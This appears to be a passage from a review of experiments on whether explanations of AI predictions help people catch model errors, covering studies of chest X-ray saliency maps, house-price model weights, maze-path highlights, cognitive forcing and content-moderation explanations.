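All of these experiments rest on the assumption that a heatmap contains some sign of error for people to notice. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) checked this by computer. They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions about findings such as fluid or a collapsed lung. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms, depending on the classifier and the site.

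The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the heatmap inside the chest ÷ share of the picture that the chest occupies

If the chest fills half of the picture and contains 80% of the heatmap, enrichment is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. A value of 1 means the heatmap is no more concentrated on the chest than on the rest of the picture. One might expect false alarms to have lower values, because the classifier may have reacted to something irrelevant, such as a marker at the edge of the film.

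The table gives the results for one of the classifiers, a convolutional network. The first two columns of figures show how often a randomly chosen correct flag would score higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows how this figure changed when the researchers added enrichment to an error detector based on confidence.

| Test site | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
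|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Chapagai and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either classifier at any site, allowing for statistical uncertainty. In Hanoi, enrichment made the convolutional network's error detector worse. At the training hospital, more concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was a sign that the classification was correct. Recalibrating the detector with local cases helped it detect some missed findings but did not help it detect false alarms.

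For this type of network, there is a mathematical reason to expect a heatmap to add little to the score. Before negative values are removed, the values in a Grad-CAM map satisfy

sum of the map over all positions = number of positions × (score − constant)

The heatmap therefore divides the classifier's score among the parts of the image. It can show where the evidence is, but it does not independently check whether that evidence is good. A confident false alarm also has strong evidence somewhere in the image, and in these X-rays it was usually in the chest, as it was for correct flags.

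Enrichment may understate what a radiologist can learn from a heatmap, because it treats every part of the chest alike. A radiologist could notice, for example, that the map for a collapsed lung is centred on the heart. Enrichment may also overstate what a radiologist can learn, because a computer can use differences too slight for people to see. Measures of heatmap quality are a poor guide to human performance. Nguyen and colleagues compared how well heatmaps located the object with how accurately people judged the label, and found correlations from −0.12 to 0.22.

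Chapagai and colleagues' results suggest that readers would catch few false alarms by checking whether the heatmap falls on the chest, which is the simplest check they could make. More than 97% of the convolutional network's flags would have passed this check, including nearly all of the false alarms. The study did not test any radiologists, so it does not show what a reader would notice.

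## House prices: two or eight visible model inputs

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model that predicted apartment prices, not a classifier. It still bears directly on the amount of explanation because everyone saw the same predictions and only how much they were shown about the model changed, whereas comparisons of heatmaps usually change the method along with the amount.

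The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in total. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other also used the number of bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and a school. Each version's weights were either visible or hidden, which made four conditions. A fifth group had no model.

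To keep the predictions the same, the researchers built the eight-input version around the weights of the two-input one. They then chose apartments that both versions priced the same, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, so people with the two-input version knew things that their model didn't use.

Participants first practised on ten apartments in New York and learned what each had sold for. They then saw twelve more without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model priced them far too high. Participants received a flat fee regardless of accuracy.

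### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

People who saw the two-input version with its weights could work out every prediction themselves:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, so it would value the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000.

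The researchers invented this apartment because they found no real one on which both versions of the model made the same large mistake. It therefore has no true price, so the only available measure is how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction. The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two versions predicted $1.19 million and $1.10 million.

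Visible weights ought to help with apartments like these, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected, because anyone who reads that each bathroom adds $350,000 can see where the price comes from.

### Better guesses about the model, worse corrections

The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants. A lower figure in the first column means people understood the model better. A lower figure in the second column means they followed the model more closely.

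| Participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own price and model's | Error in own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
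| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Two visible weights made the model much easier to predict, but people who saw eight weights guessed worse than people who saw none. This may be because few people want to multiply and add eight numbers for each apartment.

Understanding the model better did not make people follow it more closely. The preregistered comparison between two inputs with visible weights and eight with hidden weights found no significant difference (p = 0.5). People would have done better by following the model more closely, because its displayed predictions were off by only about $165,000 on these apartments.

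On the three-bathroom apartment, people with visible weights did worse. Their average price was about $1.43 million, compared with $1.30 million for people with hidden weights. On average, they therefore corrected the model's price by about $70,000, while people with hidden weights corrected it by about $200,000. The difference between visible and hidden weights was significant (p = 0.003), but the difference between two and eight inputs was not (p = 0.29).

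All four groups with a model priced both unusual apartments higher than the group without one. For the real apartment, having a model made people less accurate, and seeing its weights made them even less accurate.

The full results show another possible drawback of visible weights, which the researchers did not emphasise. On the ordinary apartments, people's price estimates were about $12,000 further from the model's when the weights were visible than when they were hidden (p = 0.016). This difference is only 1% of the average price, and the comparison was not preregistered. If the difference is real, visible weights made people follow the model slightly less when it was useful and more when it was badly wrong.

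This experiment measured correction as the absolute distance from the model's price, so someone who raised an inflated price even further counted as having corrected it. This may explain why, for the real apartment, people who could see the model's weights gave estimates significantly further from the true price than people who couldn't, even though both groups were about equally far from the model's price. Some of those who saw the weights may have gone above the model's prediction.

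A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The pattern was the same. The model priced the three-bathroom apartment at about $150,000, while people who could see the model's weights priced it at $141,000 and people who couldn't priced it at $127,000.

### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who saw the weights overlooked the odd combination of rooms because they had so many numbers in front of them. They call this information overload. In the version published in 2021, they specify that they mean competition for attention on the screen, not strain on working memory.

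This idea came partly from a third experiment, in which visible weights did no detectable harm. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, then revised their prices with its help. So they had first looked at every apartment without weights to distract them.

The difference may also have come from the number people saw on the screen when they gave their final price. In the first two experiments, this was their guess of the model's prediction. People who could predict the model well had guessed a very high number, and may have stayed close to it. In the third experiment, it was their own earlier price.

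The fourth experiment was designed to distinguish between these explanations. Its 800 participants saw only the two-input version and no longer guessed the model's prediction, so that guess could not influence them. When shown an unusual apartment, half of them also saw a message pointing out its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The three-bathroom apartment appeared again, along with an even stranger one that had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

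| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Weights visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, visible weights again led to smaller corrections. This time the researchers counted upward and downward changes separately, which fixed the measure's earlier weakness. Nobody guessed the model's prediction this time, so the harm can't depend on people having done so.

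With the message, the difference between visible and hidden weights disappeared on the larger apartment and was no longer significant on the smaller one (p = 0.10). However, a loss of significance is weaker evidence that the message had an effect than a significant reduction in the difference would be. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that the message reduced the difference on the larger apartment, but the reduction on the smaller one, from $110,000 to $50,000, could easily be due to chance.

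These results fit the overload explanation, but they don't establish it. The message drew attention to the bathrooms and also told people to allow for them. Someone who had noticed all three bathrooms but assumed the model had priced them sensibly would now have a reason to lower the price.

This display also seems unlikely to overload anyone. The two-input version shows only two weights and one fixed deduction, yet it still caused the harm. If the number of figures were the problem, eight weights should be clearly worse than two. The researchers point out that people who saw eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices. But they noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, the pattern concerns ordinary apartments, and the largest difference in price errors between the groups with a model was $16,000.

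The weights may instead have made the model's prediction more convincing. A price of $1.5 million looks absurd for a one-bedroom apartment of this size, but less so next to a calculation that adds $350,000 for each of three bathrooms. The arithmetic is correct, but the weight is wrong, and spotting that requires some knowledge of what a third bathroom is worth.

Showing another group just as many irrelevant numbers could separate overload from persuasion. If overload is the cause, those people should miss the bathrooms too. Tracking where people look would also help. The researchers acknowledge that they recorded nothing about how participants reached their answers.

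Whatever the cause, the message worked without giving any information about the model. It lowered people's price estimates for the larger apartment by about $160,000 when they could see the model's weights and $50,000 when they couldn't. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments the model had overpriced, and showed the message only for those. A real system would have to find unusual cases by itself, and would also flag some that the model had priced correctly. The experiment doesn't show how many good predictions people would then reject.

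### Complete explanations of a music recommender

An earlier study had found that people benefited from longer explanations. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, gave 17 people song recommendations with printed explanations of how the system had chosen them. They varied two properties. Soundness is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. (This differs from a comprehensive highlight, which concerns only a single input.)

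The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed examples of these trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single test on one feature. The most complete explanations added a flow chart of the whole process, the system's confidence, and all 15 listeners whose tastes it had used. The least complete showed only five of those listeners.

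Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding by counting people's correct and incorrect statements about how the recommender worked. Three of the four best scores came from people who saw explanations that were both very sound and very complete. Most people who saw the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to work best and the fullest version to overwhelm people. Explanations that were sound but incomplete did not help much either.

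Each version had only four or five participants, so these results are hints at best. The scoring also favoured complete explanations, because people could earn credit for describing a process that the flow chart had shown them. Participants had more reason to study the sheets than a busy moderator would, because a researcher asked them after every song why the system had picked it.

The study did not measure speed or error detection, and song recommendations have no correct answer to check them against. Some participants did notice poor explanations. One person in the single-feature group wondered why the explanations kept mentioning only loudness, and that group gave the three lowest trust ratings. Short explanations may therefore make people suspicious of the explanations, which is different from noticing that the system's output is wrong.

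### Longer rules take longer to check

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the length of explanations more precisely. They invented aliens with unusual diets and illnesses so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Each explanation was a set of rules, for example that an alien who is calm on a sunny day wants vegetables and grains. The sets were 2, 5 or 10 lines long. Other versions varied the number of newly defined concepts or how often terms were repeated.

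Participants used the rules to predict the system's recommendation, to check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or to decide whether a change in the facts would matter. Each extra line added about one second to their response time, and each new concept added about six seconds. None of the changes in length or complexity significantly affected accuracy.

This is good evidence about speed but more limited evidence about accuracy, because the researchers told people to put accuracy first and excluded those who failed the practice questions. The 367 people who remained, out of 900 recruited, had already shown that they could follow such rules.

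One of the tasks was to check a recommendation, but the study did not measure error detection in the usual sense. A harmful recommendation would still count as correct if it followed from bad rules. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) treat noticing a system's mistakes as a separate task in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier version of the same work. The model's price for the three-bathroom apartment is such a mistake, even though it follows perfectly from the visible weights.

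### Later tests with prices and tables of data

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether the advantage of short explanations extends to another task. They showed 796 people bar charts explaining two models' predictions of Airbnb prices. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants had to pick which model would be more accurate, and the correct answer was always the New York model. The charts showed between 1 and 19 inputs, and the number of inputs had no detectable effect on participants' choices.

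Dinu and colleagues tested whether people could choose the better model, not whether they could predict a model's output or correct a particular mistake, so their study is not a replication. They accept the earlier results but doubt that people's ability to predict a model is a good measure of their ability to judge it. Their own task was also difficult. People were right 61.6% of the time with SHAP explanations and 54.8% with random ones.

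Plain-language explanations have also affected reliance and accuracy differently. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions from census and student records with an AI's help. Those who saw a neutral written explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further.

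*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reported a more encouraging result, also using house prices. It asked people to estimate both the true price and the AI's prediction, and tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict another price. Explanations that gave ranges of values were associated with smaller errors in people's estimates of the true price. As with the hotel reviews, people may have followed a good model more closely, so the result does not show that they would have noticed an unusual input such as a third bathroom.

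## Mazes, graphs and spelling: complete and incomplete explanations

When people estimated house prices, those who saw more of the model corrected its worst mistakes less. In some other experiments, people caught more errors when they saw an explanation, and the clearest cases come from puzzles such as mazes. Anyone can check the answer to a maze by seeing whether the path crosses a wall, but rereading a comment won't establish how many people find it toxic. Puzzles are therefore useful for finding out what an explanation has to do to expose an error, but they can't show how often the explanations of ordinary content classifiers do it.

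### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked why so many experiments had found no benefit from explanations. They argue that people who accept a wrong prediction are often making a sensible choice. Someone given an AI's answer can accept it with no effort, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it, perhaps using an explanation. People weigh the effort of each option against the risk of being wrong, though not necessarily consciously.

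Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this cost-benefit account in words, but simple arithmetic captures most of it. If a check always reveals the right answer, it is worth making when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of a right answer > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a right answer is worth 50 cents. Checking then gains a person 10 cents on average. Someone who would rather give up 10 cents than spend two minutes tracing a maze's corridors will accept the AI's answer. An explanation changes that only if it makes checking much quicker, so one that takes as long to read as the task takes to do doesn't help.

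On this view, the film, beer and book reviews in earlier experiments were too easy for explanations to save effort, since people can judge a short review about as quickly as they can study its highlights. The law school questions were hard enough, but the written arguments were also hard to check. Explanations should reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

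### A path that runs through a wall

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to vary the two kinds of effort separately. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. The easy mazes were 10 by 10 grids, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI chose an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback, which gave them some idea of how often the AI was wrong, and then did the test mazes without feedback.

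Whenever the AI was wrong, its path to the exit went through a wall. Suppose the AI answers "exit B" in a hard maze where the right answer is exit C. The table shows what a participant would see in each of the five versions.

| Version | What the participant sees | How they can catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | "Exit B" | Solve the maze |
| Highlighted path | A red line from the start to exit B, crossing a wall on the way | Follow the line and notice the crossing |
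| Written directions | "Left, up, right, up…" beside the maze | Trace every step on the grid until one hits a wall |
| Path that stops | A red line that ends at the wall | Notice that the line never reaches exit B |
| Path that changes colour | A line that is red up to the wall and blue beyond it | Notice the blue |

The written directions contain as much information as the highlighted path but take far more work to check. The path that stops contains less information about the AI's route than the full line and is easier to check. The amount of explanation and the effort of checking it therefore vary separately here, whereas in experiments with highlighted words they usually change together.

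Participants counted as overreliant when they chose the same wrong exit as the AI. This is a fairly good measure of error detection, because it doesn't treat people as overreliant if they noticed the AI's error but then chose another wrong exit. With four exits, someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong answer only a quarter of the time.

### Estimates from the five studies

The five studies had 731 participants in total. Study 1 compared predictions with highlighted paths (340 people), and Study 2 added written directions (170 more). Study 3 added the two versions that mark the wall (31 more), and Study 4 varied the pay (114). Study 5 measured how much people valued the explanations (76).

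A positive estimate in the table means more overreliance in the group named first.

| Study | Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium vs easy mazes, prediction only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| 1 | Prediction only vs highlighted path, easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Prediction only vs highlighted path, medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Prediction only vs highlighted path, hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
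| 2 | Written directions vs highlighted path, medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Written directions vs highlighted path, hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 3 | Prediction only vs path that stops, hard | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
| 3 | Highlighted path vs path that stops, hard | 1.48 | −0.49 to 3.60 |
| 3 | Highlighted path vs path that changes colour, hard | 39.82 | 3.84 to 152.03 |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents, hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
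| 4 | Prediction only vs highlighted path, hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These figures appear to be differences in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. They are not percentage points. If so, the 1.74 for hard mazes means that someone who would accept half of the wrong answers with the prediction alone would accept about 15% of them with the highlighted path. The interval corresponds to a range of 6% to 29%, so the effect could be large or very large.

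An unplanned analysis also found that highlighted paths raised accuracy on the hard mazes. People who had only become more suspicious would have lost accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Study 4 found the benefit of highlighted paths again with new participants. The maze results are much better evidence that an explanation can improve error detection than any results from the toxic comments or hotel reviews.

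The evidence that difficulty decides whether an explanation helps is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the result for easy mazes as confirming their prediction of no difference, but the interval for easy mazes runs from −1.68 to 2.17, which includes the 1.74 found for hard ones. Highlighted paths may have been just as useful, in proportion, on easy mazes, but there was little overreliance to remove because the researchers had kept only easy mazes that all six test solvers got right. They don't report a direct comparison of the two effects, which they would need to show that the effect grows with difficulty.

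Study 2 supports the account in a different way. People accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with highlighted paths, and an unplanned analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation at any level of difficulty. A longer explanation that nobody wants to trace square by square is apparently about as good as none. (The comparison isn't fully randomised, because the researchers recruited everyone in the written group later and reused the highlighted-path group from Study 1.)

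The first three studies paid a flat $4, regardless of accuracy. In Study 4, participants earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other. The design implies that the AI was wrong on 4 of the 16 mazes, so checking its answers perfectly would have gained an average of about a quarter of a cent per maze in one half and 12.5 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher, as the account predicts. Someone who accepts a wrong answer for a cent but not for 50 cents could presumably have caught it for a cent too.

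Study 5 measured how much pay participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between 100 credits for working with only the AI's prediction and a smaller sum for working with an explanation as well. The first offer was 50 credits, and the next was 25 if they accepted or 75 if they refused. After five choices, the final offer showed roughly how much the explanation was worth to them. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People evidently want explanations that save them work, but these results don't directly show whether they catch errors.

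### Sixteen people and fifteen people

Nobody who saw the path change colour accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance can fall to zero if the error is obvious enough. But only 15 people saw this version and 16 saw the path that stops at the wall, compared with 85 in each of the other groups.

According to the description of the procedure, each person saw three wrong answers, so the zero comes from about 45 judgements. If 18% of people would sometimes accept a wrong answer even with the blue line in front of them, a sample of 15 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The interval in the table, from 3.84 to 152.03, is extremely wide because when a group makes no errors, the data put no upper limit on how much better it is.

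The evidence for the path that stops is even weaker. People accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the prediction alone, but the comparison with the complete highlighted path, which tests whether a less complete explanation works better, is inconclusive. Study 3 was also exploratory, with no hypotheses recorded in advance, and the researchers added the two small groups to data they already had. On its own, it provides little more than a reason to test these displays properly.

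Both displays have a more awkward problem. To stop the line at the wall or turn it blue there, the software has to detect that the AI's path has crossed a wall, which is enough to establish that the answer is wrong. It could then withhold the answer or have the AI try again, without involving a person. The warning about the three-bathroom apartment had the same weakness. A content classifier has no equivalent of a wall that software could use to catch its mistakes automatically.

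The plain highlighted path doesn't have this problem, because it only shows the AI's route and leaves the person to spot any wall crossing. It is still an unusually good explanation. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right, and one that crosses a wall proves that the AI's reasoning failed, whereas highlighting "moron" in a comment proves neither. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations and that their results may not extend to some cases, including toxicity prediction and highlights of words or image regions.

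The researchers had first tried something closer to an ordinary text task. In two earlier experiments, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one paragraph (easy) or five (hard), and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The effects looked small, so the researchers stopped early and never reported the figures. They think five paragraphs were still too easy, and participants' comments give this some support. In the hard condition without explanations, at least 7 of 17 people in one experiment and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming or searching. The researchers may well be right, but their account succeeded on a task they chose after the effects on another had looked small. Pilot tests also showed that details as small as a progress bar or a name for the AI could change the results.

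In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos suggested that developers don't have many real explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself, adding, "Maybe we need to build some."

Fluent written explanations do not seem to be enough for people to detect AI errors. People can sometimes see from a maze path itself that it is wrong, which they usually can't do with a plausible paragraph. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with or without them. The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, and this effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

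### Showing part of the solution

If a path that stops at a wall helps people, it does so by making the error hard to miss. Leaving something out could also help by making people finish the reasoning themselves. These two mechanisms differ from each other and from relieving information overload. A minimal highlight on a toxic comment uses neither mechanism, since it omits the second insult without pointing to an error or showing that something is missing.

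De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a graph, a network of points joined by links of different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

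In an invented example, an AI recommends a route through a graph as the shortest. Its links measure 4, 5 and 3, a total of 12, but another route totals 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. Without an explanation, a person who doubts the AI has to work out both totals. A complete explanation would give them the first total, so they could immediately look for a shorter route. An incomplete one might stop at 4 + 5 = 9, so they would have to add the last link themselves, which might prompt them to check the other links too.

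According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting chatbot users from manipulation, people who saw part of the solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. The complete solution worked better still, although the 2025 paper's title might suggest that people do best when the explanation is incomplete. So far, there is no reason to shorten a good explanation for tasks like these.

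As with the law school questions, people who reject a wrong answer may still not find the right one, so accuracy may rise less than overreliance falls.

Spelling is the closest of these tasks to everyday work with text, but it is still very different from text classification. People can check "libary" in a dictionary, but they have no similar reference for classifying hotel reviews or abusive comments. They can complete an incomplete explanation only with their own judgement, which the AI was supposed to help with.

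### Making people think before they see the advice

De Jong and colleagues' idea of making people finish the reasoning comes from work on cognitive forcing. A cognitive forcing function interrupts people as they make a quick, intuitive decision and pushes them to think it through. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI explanations in *To Trust or to Think*.

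They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one, choosing each time from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested a replacement. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for four possible substitutes.

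The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, always because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. For example, on a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, it would miss the rice and suggest replacing something else. Anyone who compared the list of ingredients in the explanation with the photograph could therefore see the error.

In the simple explanation conditions, the AI's suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing conditions, people had to either click a button to see the advice, make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

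Later papers sometimes describe these designs as stricter than they were. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues required people to consider explicitly why a suggestion might be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues hoped the designs would make people think harder, but a person could click the button or wait out the 30 seconds and then accept the advice without thinking about it.

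The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The column for correct advice is calculated from the published averages, using the fact that each person judged 12 meals per condition and the AI was right on 9 of them and wrong on 3. For simple explanations, this gives (0.56 × 12 − 0.08 × 3) ÷ 9, or about 72%.

| Participants had | Right when AI was wrong | Followed AI when it was wrong | Right when AI was right (calculated) | Right overall |
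|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 40% | 42% |
| Simple explanation | 8% | 64% | 72% | 56% |
| Explanation with forcing | 27% | 48% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant. But people without any AI did much better on these meals than either group with AI, so forcing reversed less than half of the loss in accuracy.

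Forcing also made people less likely to follow correct advice. When the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient 72% of the time with simple explanations and 67% with forcing. The correct ingredient was the one the AI recommended, so these figures imply that people rejected or never used about 28% and 33% of its correct advice, respectively. Buçinca and colleagues don't report these rates, and the calculation is rough, but Vasconcelos and colleagues write that the forcing functions reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Per 12 meals, forcing added a little over half a correct answer when the AI was wrong and removed a little under half when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

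People rejected about 36% of wrong suggestions and 28% of correct ones with simple explanations, compared with about 52% and 33% with forcing. *d′* rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing seems to have made people better at telling good advice from bad, not only more suspicious. Both values are still poor, and some rejections were surely careless clicks rather than judgements about the AI.

Everyone who had AI help saw an explanation, and all the forcing versions used the same one. The experiment therefore shows that when and how people see an explanation matters, but it doesn't show whether forcing would have worked as well with the suggestion alone. Making people choose an ingredient before they see any advice might work without an explanation.

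People rated the versions that forced them to think as more complex, and they tended to do best on the AI's mistakes in the conditions they trusted and preferred least. In the mazes, by contrast, people gave up pay to get the explanations that reduced overreliance most. This difference fits the cost-benefit account, because a highlighted path makes the AI's answer easier to check, while forcing makes it more work to accept. A designer who relies on users' preferences would keep the highlighted path and drop the forcing.

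### Who does the extra thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also used four questions to measure need for cognition, a person's inclination to think hard and enjoy it. They split participants into a higher and a lower half and concluded that forcing mainly helped the higher half, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the higher half went from 2% to 11% correct on the full task of choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. The lower half went from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But both halves improved significantly and by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half.

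With simple explanations, people in the higher half followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient more often than those in the lower half (77% vs. 50%). Both halves were right about equally often, so the higher half wasn't worse at noticing errors. People in the lower half more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested. Low overreliance can therefore be a sign of inattention as well as of careful checking.

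The maze experiments found no clear link between need for cognition and how much an explanation helped on hard mazes (estimate 0.35, interval −0.76 to 1.49). On medium mazes, an unplanned analysis found that explanations were less helpful to people with a higher need for cognition. If that holds up, an explanation that is easy to check mostly helps people who would otherwise not bother to think the problem through, whereas forcing may be most helpful to people who already like to think.

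Difficulty may also affect the two mechanisms in opposite ways. A highlighted path saves more work when the maze is harder. But people can only finish someone else's reasoning if they are capable of it. De Jong (2026) reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that people in the 2025 experiments engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason alone and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing would then be weakest on hard cases, where an undetected error is most likely.

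Word highlights may have the same limitation. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024) reports that feature-based explanations, which show what in the input influenced the prediction, reduced overreliance for easy decisions. This can be reconciled with the maze results, because people can check a maze path without knowing where the exit is, while a highlighted feature is useful only if they already know roughly what it should mean.

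Forcing doesn't always work, even for serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Where it does work, it takes time. A moderator who judged 500 comments a day and waited 30 seconds for each prediction would spend more than four hours a day waiting. De Jong doubts that employers who measure output would accept such delays. De Jong also expects people to get used to repeated prompts and start answering them without thinking, as they do with computer security warnings. Nearly all the evidence comes from single sessions, which are too short for this habit to develop.

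## Content moderation: written reasons and competing evidence

Highlights did not make people more accurate at judging toxic comments, perhaps because most people can find rude words without help. Some posts are offensive without containing rude words. In an example from *BiasX* by Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), the writer tells a woman to "get one of the boys to carry that out" because it is too heavy for her. No word in the post is worth highlighting, but a written explanation can state its implication that women are physically weak.

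Other posts look offensive but aren't, such as an outburst full of swearing about the autumn weather. According to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which covers tweets in several languages, no threshold lets a classifier catch most hate speech without also flagging a lot of harmless content. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were profane or aggressive but did not target a protected group.

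### Stating the implied stereotype

Zhang and colleagues recruited 454 people on Mechanical Turk to act as moderators, and each judged the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy. The researchers picked the other 20 from posts that a toxicity classifier had got wrong. Of these 20, ten were subtly toxic ("hard toxic") and ten were harmless but looked toxic ("hard non-toxic").

Participants chose one of four actions: allow the post, class it as rude or angry but not prejudiced ("lenient"), add a warning that it was prejudiced ("moderate"), or block it as hate speech.

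One group saw no explanation. A second saw only whom the post targeted, such as "women". The other two groups also saw a sentence stating the implied stereotype. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, wrote the sentences for one group, and two of the researchers wrote them for the other. For harmless posts, the sentence gave a reason to leave the post up, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

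| Participants saw | All posts | Hard toxic | Hard non-toxic | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Targeted group and model-written sentence | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Targeted group and expert-written sentence | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

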